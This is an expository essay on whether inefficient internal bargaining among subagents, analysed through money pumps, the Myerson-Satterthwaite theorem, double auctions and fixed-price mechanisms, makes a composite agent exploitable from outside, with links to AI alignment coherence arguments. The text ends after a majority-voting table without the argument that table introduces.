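# Whether inefficient internal bargaining makes a composite agent exploitable from outside

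## What a composite agent is and what it means to exploit one

A composite agent is a system whose choices come out of bargaining, voting or vetoing among several subagents, each with its own goals and information. Suppose one has two subagents, S and B, and S holds an item worth 0.50 to S and 0.60 to B. Any price between those two values would leave both better off. But each knows only its own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. So S asks for 0.58, hoping that B's value is high, and B offers 0.48, hoping that S's value is low. They do not trade, and they miss a joint gain of 0.10. The question is whether an outsider who knows no more about S and B than they know about each other can profit from this kind of failure at their expense.

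Economists call what a party privately knows its type; here the types are the two values, 0.50 and 0.60. An outcome is Pareto-dominated if some other outcome would make at least one party better off and none worse off. The outcome in which S keeps the item is Pareto-dominated, because a sale at 0.55 would give S and B an extra 0.05 each. Some results in decision theory, usually called coherence arguments, seem to imply that an agent that ends up with a Pareto-dominated outcome can be exploited. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies agreements among parties with private information, shows that subagents like S and B sometimes cannot reach every agreement that would help them both. It is not obvious how the two theories fit together.

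### Households, firms, minds and networks

Two partners who must decide whether to move for one partner's job form a composite agent. The household moves or stays, and each partner alone knows how much he or she would mind either outcome. A firm is also a composite agent. Its workshop may have a machine that its laboratory needs more, and each department head has a reason to misstate what the machine is worth.

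In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth extends the idea to markets and the human mind. He describes a pizza committee that changes its order only by unanimous consent. One member wants pepperoni whatever else is on the pizza, and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, but it won't swap one topping for the other. Its preferences are incomplete because they neither rank the two toppings nor treat them as equally good. Wentworth shows that a committee of this kind can reproduce any set of preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. He conjectures that humans behave more like such a committee than like a single optimiser.

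An AI system can be built as a composite, as when several language models with separate budgets negotiate over a job, or it can be interpreted as one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes a single network as a pool of subagents. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word, and its utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The paper uses the logarithm because training pushes networks to maximise that quantity. The composite's distribution is the product of the subagents' distributions, each raised to the power of a weight, rescaled to sum to one. A subagent gains from membership if its expected utility is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own.

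They prove that with only two possible outcomes, no choice of weights makes one of two differing subagents better off without making the other worse off. Suppose one subagent assigns the outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. Pooling them at equal weight gives 0.5 and 0.5, and each subagent's expected utility falls from about −0.50 to −0.92. With three or more outcomes, there are groups in which every member gains. S and B missed a joint gain that was available to them, whereas some combinations in the pooling model have no joint gain at all. The model takes each distribution as it is and the weights as given, so the subagents don't bargain and can't hide anything.

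### Money pumps and dominated strategies

The standard picture of exploitation is the money pump, a series of offers that the agent accepts one by one and that together produce a sure loss. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions on his pizza. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts an offer to switch to onion for free, and another to switch from onion back to mushroom for free. He ends up with the mushroom slice he was about to get at the start and one penny less.

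The philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a stricter test for such stories in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The victim must know the whole series of offers in advance, and the exploiter must not rely on knowledge that the victim lacks, since losing to a better-informed party need not be irrational. The simple pump can fail under these conditions. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and starts with A. It is offered C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B plus a fee. An agent that reasons backwards sees that it would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A minus the fee. It prefers C to that, so it takes the first trade, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

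Gustafsson repairs the money pump by having the exploiter ask for payment first. The agent holds A, and the exploiter offers to let it keep A and stop there for a small fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers to swap A for B, and if it refuses again, to swap A for C. The agent would accept C at the last step. Foreseeing this, it would accept B at the middle step, because it prefers B to C. Its first choice is therefore effectively between paying the fee to keep A and ending up with B, and it pays. It could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

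Yudkowsky calls the diner's behavior a dominated strategy, meaning that some other available strategy is at least as good in every case and better in some. He also gives an example without a cycle. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She would have done better not to trade at all, however she values oranges against apples.

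Commenters on a later post about subagents disagreed about what "dominated" should mean when outcomes depend on chance. Thornley counts a strategy as dominated if another leads to a lottery that the agent prefers. Another commenter wanted to compare final outcomes state by state, ignoring the agent's preferences over lotteries. The state-by-state reading is easier to apply to S and B, where a state is a pair of values, one for each subagent. But the definition also depends on what is "available", which is harder to determine for two parties who cannot see each other's values than it was for Alice.

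An agent can also follow a dominated strategy without anyone exploiting it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives and can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves a hundred patients. If he buys the transplant and leaves the training unfunded, the same budget could have saved more lives, but no outsider has taken anything from him. Writers on coherence often don't distinguish "throws away resources" from "can be exploited". So far, the 0.10 that S and B failed to realise looks like the hospital's loss, in that no outsider took it.

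### The coherence argument

An agent maximises expected utility if we can assign probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes such that the agent always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. The first premise of the coherence argument is that an agent that can't be represented this way is liable to follow dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently capable AI systems will not follow dominated strategies. The argument concludes that such systems will maximise expected utility.

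Yudkowsky's own statement is more qualified than the summary. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but replies that if a powerful machine is going in circles too subtly for people to notice, it will still look coherent to them.

For beliefs, the first premise has an exact form. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a proposal for testing language models, the economist Isaiah Andrews defines a Dutch book as a set of bets on which the agent's net payoff is negative in every state of the world. He cites de Finetti's theorem that an agent avoids all Dutch books if and only if its stated probabilities fit some genuine probability measure. An agent that assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain will consider 1.20 a fair price for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay 1.00. Andrews measures the incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked,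 which in this example is 0.10. He also stresses that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and terrible goals.

For lotteries with finitely many outcomes, Gustafsson derives expected utility preferences from four axioms: completeness (the agent ranks any two options or is indifferent between them), transitivity, independence and continuity. He offers money pumps against agents who violate any of the first three, and something just short of a money pump against those who violate continuity. Completeness matters most for composite agents, because a committee whose members hold vetoes routinely violates it.

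### Where the question came from

In 2019 Wentworth thought that violating completeness was harmless, writing that his pizza committee neither wasted resources nor left itself open to exploitation. He had changed his mind by 2023, when *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023) described two people, John and David, who must share a pizza and can each veto a change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best of the three and John likes it least. John therefore vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. As a result, the pair refuses both steps of a route from mushroom to pepperoni, even though both want that change.

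Wentworth and Lorell argue that John and David would do better to sign a contract beforehand in which they give up some vetoes, at random if necessary. This contract, they argue, gives the pair a single utility function (Thornley disputes that incomplete preferences need any such repair). If arbitrary contracts are possible, they say, John and David only have to agree on one. A composite could then end up with a dominated result only through "some kind of bargaining breakdown".

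That phrase is relevant to S and B. One reader commented on the post that economic theory predicts breakdowns. Contracts may be expensive to make, and even free ones may fail to attract the parties because of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem applies when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, and either might turn out to value it more. In that case, no procedure that both would willingly join can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The reader anticipated the reply that clever contracts could disclose private information only under agreed conditions, but thought such contracts would probably be expensive too.

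The objection has force because John and David have no private information in the example. The post lists both their utilities, and the contract depends on those numbers. Wentworth and Lorell do consider subagents with different beliefs about which offers will come, and suggest that bets or insurance between them might rescue the argument, but a subagent that hides how much it wants something poses a different problem. The exception they mention in passing may therefore cover a large share of real composites. If it does, the coherence argument seems to imply that these composites are exploitable, but it remains unclear who could exploit them and for how much.

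### Four things "exploitable" can mean

The question is difficult partly because "exploitable" can refer to several relations between a composite and an outsider. The examples below use S and B, with values of 0.50 and 0.60 where the numbers matter.

| Sense | What happens to the subagents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss | They end jointly poorer in every possible state. | An outsider moves the item from S to B and back to S, and collects a fee of 0.01 on the way. |
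| Expected loss | They end jointly worse off on average than if the outsider had stayed away. | Each pays 0.05 for advice on bargaining against the other; the advice sometimes rescues a valuable trade, but on average it adds only 0.03 to their joint gain. |
| Worse terms | They jointly get less from the outsider than one agent with their combined values and information would. | S sells the item to an outsider for 0.55, where a single agent would have held out for more than 0.60. |
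| Captured gain | The outsider keeps part of a gain they had failed to realise, and neither is worse off than without the outsider. | An outsider buys the item from S at 0.53, sells it to B at 0.57 and keeps 0.04. |

The senses of exploitation differ in what they compare the subagents' position with. A money pump or a Dutch book produces a sure loss, which is how the textbook examples show a defect in the agent. Getting worse terms means doing worse than a hypothetical agent that knows both values. In the example, S ends up 0.05 better off than it would have been without the outsider, so a composite can get worse terms and still gain from the deal.

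Captured gain is even further from the ordinary meaning of exploitation, since S and B each gain 0.03 and would presumably welcome the broker. But Wentworth and Lorell use this sense when they discuss economics. They write that if subagents with vetoes leave gains unrealised, a third party could in principle arrange the contract and take a share, and they ask economists who believe that markets are composites of this kind why those economists aren't rich yet. To choose the prices 0.53 and 0.57, the broker relies on both values, which the table lists. An outsider who knows only that each value lies between 0 and 1 would have to get S and B to reveal information that they would not reveal to each other.

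## Why private information leaves gains unrealised inside the agent

S and B would each have gained 0.05 from an honest conversation, but each has a reason to misstate its value. Suppose they hand the decision to a referee. Each reports a value, and if B's report is higher, B gets the item and pays the midpoint of the two reports. If both are honest and S's value is 0.50, S's expected gain is 0.0625. If S instead claims 0.67 while B stays honest, S loses the sale whenever B's value lies between 0.50 and 0.67, but those sales would have earned it little. The price in the remaining sales is about 0.08 higher, and S's expected gain rises to about 0.083. B has a matching reason to understate its value.

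A referee could remove the temptation by paying S more when it admits to a low value and charging B less when it admits to a high one. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the gains from trade generally cannot cover these rewards.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let c be S's value for the item and v be B's. The first best is the outcome that S and B would choose if everyone knew both values, which means B gets the item whenever v is above c. A procedure is incentive compatible if each subagent does best by reporting its type truthfully when it expects the other to do the same. It is individually rational if each subagent, knowing its own type, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by refusing. The theorem is that no procedure can have both properties and always reach the first best unless an outsider puts in money.

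The proof assumes that the two values are independent, so S can't infer anything about B's value from its own. It also assumes that each value can fall anywhere in some interval and that the two intervals overlap, so sometimes S values the item more and sometimes B does. Finally, it assumes that the subagents can pay each other, and that each cares only about the expected sum of its money and, if it has the item, the item's value. For the departments of a firm, the money could be part of their budgets. Two partners in a household might have to compensate each other with favours, which fit the assumption less well.

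Each subagent decides whether to take part after learning its type. S may still lose from a particular sale, as long as it did not expect to lose on average when it agreed to take part. S receives exactly what B pays, with no outside subsidy. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," JET 1983* also make explicit the assumption that neither party can prove its value to the other.

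The revelation principle implies that S and B cannot escape this problem by haggling for longer or hiring a mediator. In an equilibrium of any bargaining game, neither party can gain by changing its strategy alone. Suppose S and B each told a clerk their values in confidence and let the clerk play their equilibrium strategies for them. If either could gain by lying to the clerk, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. Every equilibrium of every bargaining game therefore has the same outcomes as some incentive compatible procedure, meaning one in which neither party gains by lying. To show that no game works, it is enough to show that no such procedure does.

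### Why truthfulness costs more than trade yields

In a procedure that always reaches the first best, a seller with a value of 0.60 sells with probability 0.40, the chance that B's value is above 0.60. If S, whose value is 0.50, imitates that seller, it collects the same payments and gives up the item equally often, but the item is worth 0.10 less to it. Its expected gain is therefore 0.04 higher than that seller's. To keep S honest, the procedure must make its expected gain from telling the truth at least 0.04 higher than that seller's too.

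This becomes an exact rule as the step between neighbouring values shrinks to zero. As c falls, S's expected gain must rise at a rate equal to its probability of selling. Under first-best trade, a seller with value t sells with probability 1 − t, so a seller with value c must expect to gain (1 − c)²/2 more than a seller with value 1. For c = 0.50 that is 0.125. By the same reasoning, B's expected gain must rise with v at a rate equal to its probability of buying, so a buyer with value v must expect to gain v²/2 more than a buyer with value 0. For v = 0.60 that is 0.18.

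Economists call these amounts information rents. The average rent over all possible values is 1/6 for S and 1/6 for B, or 1/3 in total. First-best trade has an expected joint gain of only 1/6, because B's value exceeds S's half of the time, and the difference is then 1/3 on average. The remaining 1/6 of the rents would have to come from outside.

The same accounting gives a test for any trading rule. A sale at seller value c adds to the rent of every seller with a lower value, because each of them could have imitated the one who sold. Such sellers make up a share c of the total, so the sale costs c in rent to S. On the other side, the sale adds to the rent of every buyer with a value above v, who make up a share of 1 − v. The sale itself produces v − c. After the rents, this is left:

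(v − c) − c − (1 − v) = (2v − 1) − 2c

The average of this quantity over all pairs of values, counting zero for pairs that do not trade, equals the combined expected gain of the two types with the least to gain, a seller with value 1 and a buyer with value 0. Neither will take part if it expects a loss, so the average must not be negative (the budget condition). Myerson and Satterthwaite also prove a converse. If a trading rule meets this condition, S sells no more often when its value is higher, and B buys no less often when its value is higher, then some schedule of payments makes the rule incentive compatible and individually rational without a subsidy.

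The quantity (2v − 1) − 2c equals 2(v − c) − 1, so the condition requires B's value to exceed S's by at least 1/2 on average among the pairs that trade. Under first-best trade, the average difference is only 1/3.

For other distributions, let G(t) and F(t) be the probabilities that S's and B's values lie below t, and let g and f be the corresponding densities. The term 2c becomes c + G(c)/g(c), and 2v − 1 becomes v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). The subsidy that first-best trade requires is then the integral of G(t)(1 − F(t)) from B's lowest possible value to S's highest. If the two ranges overlap, S's value may be below t and B's above it for some t, so the integral is positive and the first best cannot be achieved without a subsidy. In the running example, the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is again 1/6.

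An outsider willing to lose money could close the gap. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026) point out in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves procedure reaches the first best with an outside subsidy. B pays the value that S reported and S receives the value that B reported, so neither can improve its own price by lying. The outsider pays the difference, which equals the whole gain from the trade. If S's value is 0.50 and B's is 0.60, B pays 0.50, S receives 0.60, and the outsider adds 0.10.

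### The best that S and B can do alone

The second best is the procedure with the largest expected joint gain among those that are incentive compatible, individually rational and need no outside subsidy. For S and B, a trade with a difference of 0.40 between the two values adds 0.40 to the joint gain and uses up 0.20 of the budget, since 2 × 0.40 − 1 = −0.20. A trade with a difference of 0.10 adds only 0.10 and uses up 0.80. The trades with the smallest differences use the most budget per unit of gain, so the second best drops them first.

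Suppose S and B trade only when v − c is at least k. The average difference among the pairs that trade is then (1 + 2k)/3. The budget condition requires this average to be at least 1/2, so k must be at least 1/4. In the second best, k takes this smallest value, and S and B trade only when B's value is at least 1/4 higher than S's.

S and B therefore lose 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades, as the probability of trade falls from 1/2 to 9/32. The lost trades are the ones with the smallest gains, so the expected joint gain falls by a little under 16 percent, from 1/6 to 9/64 (about 0.141), a loss of 5/192 (about 0.026). A subsidy of 1/6 looks expensive by comparison, since it would add only 5/192 in gains from trade and S and B would keep the rest of the subsidy.

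With values of 0.50 and 0.60, the difference is 0.10, so S and B don't trade under the second best either. Their failure to trade in the opening example therefore doesn't show that they bargained badly. A procedure that let them trade would have to give something up for other pairs of values, so economists usually compare a procedure with others that face the same incentive constraints (a standard called incentive efficiency) rather than with the first best.

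### The double auction

S and B can reach the second best without a referee. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a game in which a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed offer. If the bid at least matches the ask, the item sells at the midpoint, and otherwise the seller keeps it. Firms face a similar problem when one division supplies another. *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information* links such games to how firms set internal prices when the two divisions do not know the supplier's costs and the receiver's benefits equally well.

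For uniform values, Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which S asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and B bids 2v/3 + 1/12. B's bid is a best reply because S's formula spreads its asks evenly between 0.25 and about 0.92. If B has a value of 0.60 and raises its bid slightly above b, it wins a few more sales at a price of about b, each worth 0.60 − b to it. But it also pays half the increase on every sale it would have won anyway, and the probability of those sales is proportional to b − 0.25. The two effects balance when 0.60 − b = (b − 0.25)/2, which gives a bid of about 0.48. The same calculation for S, with its value of 0.50, gives an ask of about 0.58. These are the offers from the opening example.

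The bid reaches the ask when 2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, which happens exactly when v − c ≥ 1/4. So this equilibrium trades in the same cases as the second best and yields the same average gain of 9/64. No other game with voluntary participation and no subsidy can yield a higher average.

But the double auction has other equilibria. If S always asks 1 and B always bids 0, neither can gain by changing its offer alone, and they never trade. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, published in 1989, describes two uncountable families of equilibria for uniform values, one with smooth strategies and one with step-like ones. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) puts their efficiency anywhere from the second best down to zero. The loss of 5/192 is therefore a minimum, and subagents that settle into a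 bad equilibrium lose more. (In the laboratory, bidders came closer to the linear equilibrium, according to *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, a report on eight experiments.)

### Fixed prices and worst cases

Another drawback of the linear equilibrium is that each subagent's offer depends on what it believes about the other's values and strategy. A cruder method is to fix a price in advance and trade only if both subagents agree to it. Honesty is then best for each subagent whatever the other does, which is a stricter property than incentive compatibility as defined above. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of Hagerty and Rogerson that only fixed prices, or lotteries over them, combine this property with voluntary participation and a balanced budget.

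*The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) gives a lower bound on the share of the first-best gain that a fixed price p secures. The bound is the smaller of the probability that the seller's value is below p and the probability that the buyer's value is above p. If the buyer's median value is above the seller's, any price between the two medians therefore secures at least half of the first-best gain.

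The expected gain at price p is the sum of what the buyer gains above p and what the seller gains below p. The buyer's part equals G(p) times the integral of 1 − F above p, and the seller's part equals (1 − F(p)) times the integral of G below p. Replacing both multipliers, G(p) and 1 − F(p), with the smaller of the two cannot increase the sum. The two integrals add up to at least the integral of G(1 − F) over all values, which is the first-best gain, because G and 1 − F are probabilities and multiplying by either cannot increase the integrand. The expected gain at p is therefore at least the smaller multiplier times the first-best gain.

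The medians of S and B are both 1/2, so McAfee's theorem guarantees them at least half of the first-best gain at a price of 1/2. They actually realise three quarters of it.

| Procedure for S and B | Trades when | Probability of trade | Expected joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First best (needs a subsidy of 1/6) | v is above c | 1/2 | 1/6, about 0.167 |
| Second best, or linear double auction | v − c is at least 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64, about 0.141 |
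| Fixed price of 1/2 | c is below 1/2 and v is above it | 1/4 | 1/8, or 0.125 |

The fixed price and the second best prevent different trades. A price of 0.55 would have let S and B trade when their values were 0.50 and 0.60, but it would have prevented a trade at values of 0.10 and 0.50, which the second best allows.

McAfee also observes that the proportional loss tends to be largest when the possible gains are small, as when the seller usually values the item more. Liu and colleagues prove that the second best always secures at least half of the first-best gain when the two values are independent, and that no larger share can be guaranteed for every pair of distributions. In their most extreme examples, S's value has a positive probability of being exactly 0, B's has a positive probability of being exactly 1, and the remaining probability is spread in between. Under the second best, they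 then trade only if S's value is 0 or B's is 1. So a composite can lose nearly half of its possible internal gains even when its subagents use the best procedure open to them, though the loss is much smaller in the uniform case.

Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, extend the guarantee of one half to markets with many buyers and sellers, each trading at most one item. They also calculate that a subsidy of 1 percent of the first-best gain raises this worst-case guarantee from 50 percent to at least 56.6 percent, and a subsidy of 10 percent raises it to about 73.5 percent. To guarantee the first best in every market, the subsidy must be as large as the whole gain. S and B in the running example need a subsidy this large, since it takes 1/6 to realise their first-best gain of 1/6. A subsidy of 0.01 would lower their cutoff from 0.25 to about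 0.225 and add about 0.0045 to their expected gain from trade.

To make lying less attractive, subagents could destroy money by having B pay more than S receives, with neither keeping the difference. Babaioff and colleagues explain that this never helps when values are independent and incentive compatibility is defined in the ordinary sense. If honesty must be best whatever the other party reports, procedures that combine lotteries with burned money can beat fixed prices by an arbitrarily large factor for some distributions, but they cannot guarantee any constant share of the first-best gain across all distributions.

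### When the assumptions fail

The impossibility result has some straightforward exceptions. If B's lowest possible value is above S's highest, a price between the two always produces a trade, whatever their exact values. Gaps in the distributions of values can also make efficient trade possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. A fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. But the impossibility returns if there is even a small positive density everywhere between 1 and 4 for the seller and between 0 and 3 for the buyer.

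More generally, the theorem can fail when the subagents' values are correlated. If S's value carries information about B's, a procedure can charge B a participation fee that depends on what S reports. Crémer and McLean, and later McAfee and Reny, showed that such fees can recover nearly all of the information rents, as McAfee recounts. The subagents of one composite often share a history or face the same circumstances, so independence is probably the least natural of the theorem's assumptions for them.

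Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough, or if the value they place on the item depends strongly enough on their wealth. The paper argues that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough.

The timing of the agreement matters especially for composite agents. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with a procedure that reaches the first best without a subsidy but leaves some types expecting a loss. Under one such contract between S and B, B gets the item whenever its report is higher, and pays S 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2 whether or not it gets the item. If B has value v and reports r, it wins with probability r and pays r²/2 + 1/12 on average. Its expected gain is vr − r²/2 − 1/12, which is highest when r = v, so B reports honestly. S has no reason to lie either.

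Before they learn their values, S and B each expect to gain 1/12 from this contract, so both would sign it. Once they know their values, a buyer whose value is below about 0.41 or a seller whose value is above about 0.59 expects to lose and would rather withdraw. If S values the item at 0.50 and B values it at 0.60, both still expect to gain when they report. B then gets the item for 0.305, which leaves B 0.295 better off but S 0.195 worse off, so the contract works only if S can't back out afterwards.

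Wentworth and Lorell's advice to sign a contract beforehand is therefore sound for subagents that can commit before they know what they want, as two departments might when their firm is founded. It doesn't help subagents that already know what they want when they first meet, because those with the least to gain will refuse to sign.

If the subagents will eventually be able to verify each other's values, they can agree on terms that depend on those values. de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, model bargaining over such contracts, where private information becomes public or verifiable by the time the parties carry them out. S and B could then agree to trade at the midpoint of their true values whenever v is above c, and neither could misstate its value when they carried out the agreement. But they would still have private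 information while bargaining over the terms, and could disagree about how to divide the gain.

The outcome also depends on who owns the item at the start. Suppose S and B each own half. The Ohio State University notes describe a procedure in which both report their values, and the one with the higher report buys the other's half for a third of that report. A subagent doesn't know in advance whether it will buy or sell, so its reason to exaggerate as a seller offsets its reason to understate as a buyer. Each therefore does best by reporting honestly. Every type expects to gain at least 1/24, and the item always goes to the subagent that values it more, without any contribution from an outsider.

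Results are more mixed in the other cases McAfee surveys. If the good is divisible, efficient exchange is possible in some circumstances. If bargaining takes place over time, the parties can eventually make every worthwhile trade, but the delay loses them as much as the missed trades would have. With many buyers and sellers of the same kind of good, the loss per trader shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the smaller side. But having more parties can also make the problem worse. According to the online reference article *Myerson & Satterthwaite (1983)*, Kominers and Weyl (2012) extended the impossibility result to a buyer who must assemble complementary pieces, such as adjoining plots of land, from many owners. A composite whose subagents each hold one indispensable piece is closer to this case than to a large market.

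### Several assets at once

Subagents usually bargain over more than one thing. Linking a large number of independent decisions can bring them close to the first best, because the law of large numbers makes the overall pattern of their values predictable. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) instead study two parties bargaining over just two assets. Each party has private values for the first asset, the second and the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of the separate values, and substitutes if it is worth less.

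The test calculates how much each party must receive to report honestly, then finds the "critical type", the one least willing to take part. In the running example, the critical types are a seller who values the item at 1 and a buyer who values it at 0, and satisfying both requires more than the gains from trade. When S and B each own half the item, the critical type of both is 1/2, and the gains are enough to satisfy both and leave a surplus. For two different assets, the results depend on who owns which asset.

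| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | The first best is never attainable | Attainable for some distributions |
| Substitutes | Attainable for some distributions | Never attainable |

Suppose a workshop owns a machine and a laboratory owns the only attachment that fits it. Each part alone may be worth little, and either department would pay a lot to complete the set. If one department values the pair at more than the combined highest values the owners could place on their separate parts, the gain can cover the information rents. If the workshop owns both parts from the start, they should stay together, so the departments are bargaining over a single item and the original impossibility applies again.

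The results for substitutes are less intuitive. When each party owns one asset, each must receive enough to satisfy an owner with the highest possible value for it, but the other party has less use for a second asset. The gains from trade are never large enough to provide both parties with that much. When one party owns both assets, the first best may be attainable because the owner may be better off giving one away. This requires that holding both assets can be worse than holding one, as with patents that carry maintenance fees. If the owner can discard an unwanted asset for free, the first best is no longer attainable.

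If the two assets are identical, so that a single number describes each party's type, concentrated ownership always rules out the first best. Dispersed ownership allows it for some distributions even when the assets are substitutes, and always allows it when the assets are complements and the parties' values come from the same distribution. So in Figueroa and Skreta's model, whether a composite must leave gains unrealised depends on whether its assets are substitutes or complements, which subagent holds them, and what its subagents keep private.

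## How the composite answers a series of outside offers

An outsider who deals with S and B can see who holds the item and which offers the pair accepts, but can't see how much each subagent values the item. Suppose S and B trade with each other through the linear double auction. The item then changes hands only if the other subagent's value exceeds the holder's by at least 1/4.

With uniform values this happens for 7 in every 16 pairs. Over many pairs, the outsider would see B end up with the item 9/32 of the time if S held it first, and 23/32 of the time if B did. Under the first best, B would end up with the item half of the time, whoever held it first.

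### Indifference or incomplete preferences

An agent that stays where it is may be indifferent between its options, or it may have incomplete preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) traces the difficulty of telling these apart to Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. It also notes that people often defend completeness on the grounds that everyone makes a choice in the end. S and B always end up with some allocation too, but which one can depend on where they started.

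The usual way to tell indifference from incomplete preferences is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent agent will then take the improved option, while an agent with incomplete preferences may still not switch. The outsider can test S and B by publicly promising B a bonus if the item passes from S to B. The bonus acts like an increase in B's value, and solving the double auction again with that value raised by s gives a cutoff for v − c of 1/4 − 3s/4, as long as s is no more than 1/3. A bonus of 0.01 therefore lowers the cutoff only from 0.25 to 0.2425. With values of 0.50 and 0.60, S and B would trade only if the bonus were at least 0.20. If B holds the item instead, promising S a bonus of 0.01 won't make them trade either. To the outsider, the pair looks like an agent with incomplete preferences.

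*Why Subagents?* explains how to interpret such behaviour as the work of a committee. Wentworth draws an arrow from each option to every option the agent would trade it for. If the arrows never form a cycle, he can place the options in a space with several dimensions so that each arrow leads to an option higher on all of them. Each dimension then represents the utility of one committee member, who vetoes any change that lowers it. The pizza committee, with one member who loves pepperoni and one who loves mushrooms, needs two dimensions.

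S and B produce the same pattern for a different reason. In Wentworth's committee, a member vetoes a change because it would hurt them. S and B can fail to trade even when a sale would help them both. An outsider who sees only the refusals can't tell a conflict of interest from a failure to share information.

Wentworth allows for facts an outsider can't see. In a financial market, past trades affect how much wealth each trader has, so the market can respond differently to the same prices depending on its history. But his argument leaves out uncertainty. He conjectured that committees of subagents with probabilistic beliefs would extend the argument, and called this a wide-open problem. His claim that a committee with vetoes is safe from exploitation therefore needs a separate check for S and B.

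### Looking for a money pump

To pump S and B, an outsider would have to return the item to its first holder and leave the pair with less money. The two arguments below are derivations for the running example rather than published theorems.

Suppose every step needs both subagents' consent, and each knows what it will gain from a step before it consents. Count a subagent's wealth as its money plus, if it holds the item, the item's value to it. Neither consents to a step that lowers its own wealth, and at least one must gain for the step to be worth taking, so their joint wealth rises at every step. A completed money pump would lower their joint wealth, so no series of accepted steps can be a money pump. This holds even though the subagents hide their values from each other, because each only needs to know its own.

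If S values the item at 0.50 and B values it at 0.60, the outsider can collect at most 0.10 for moving it from S to B, since S must receive at least 0.50 and B will pay at most 0.60. To move it back, the outsider must pay at least 0.10, since B must receive at least 0.60 and S will pay at most 0.50. The outsider therefore can't profit from the round trip and at best breaks even.

Subagents often have to decide before they know what a step will bring. Suppose that S and B share a prior, meaning that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before either learned anything private. Suppose also that each consents to a step only if it expects not to lose, given what it knows and given that the other consents. Let X be a subagent's gain from a step, counted as zero if the step doesn't go ahead. By the law of iterated expectations,

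E[X] = E[ E[X | what the subagent knows] ] ≥ 0

The same holds for both subagents at every step, so their expected joint gain from the whole series is at least zero under the shared prior. A sure loss would make that expectation negative, so S and B can lose in some states but not in all of them.

The argument depends on each subagent taking the other's consent into account. Suppose each holds a card that is red or black, sees only its own, and considers all four combinations equally likely. An outsider offers a contract that takes effect only if both sign. Under the contract, a subagent with a red card pays 1 if the other card is also red and receives 2 if it is black. A subagent with a black card pays 1 either way. A subagent that ignores the other's consent signs if its card is red, because it sees an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 2, and refuses if its card is black. If both subagents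 reason this way, the contract takes effect only when both cards are red, and each loses 1.

The outsider can also offer three similar contracts at the same time, one for each other combination of cards, and so collect 2 from careless subagents whatever the cards are. A subagent that considers when the other would sign refuses all four contracts.

Both derivations compare the subagents' position with the one they would have if they refused every offer. They don't rule out that an outsider could disturb the bargain S and B would otherwise have made with each other.

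### Conflicting beliefs and majority votes

An outsider can easily arrange a sure loss for a composite whose subagents don't share a prior. Suppose S thinks the probability of rain is 0.8 and B thinks it is 0.2, and neither has private information that would explain the difference. An outsider sells S a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and sells B a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't, each for 0.70. Each subagent expects to gain 0.10, and neither has a reason to veto the other's purchase. Together they pay 1.40 and get back 1, so they lose 0.40 whether or not it rains. Each subagent's probabilities are coherent, but no single prior would lead both to expect a gain.

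Majority voting removes the protection even if the subagents agree about all probabilities and have no secrets. Suppose three subagents, P, Q and R, choose among three options by majority vote, and each knows how much the others value every option.

| Subagent | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 2 |

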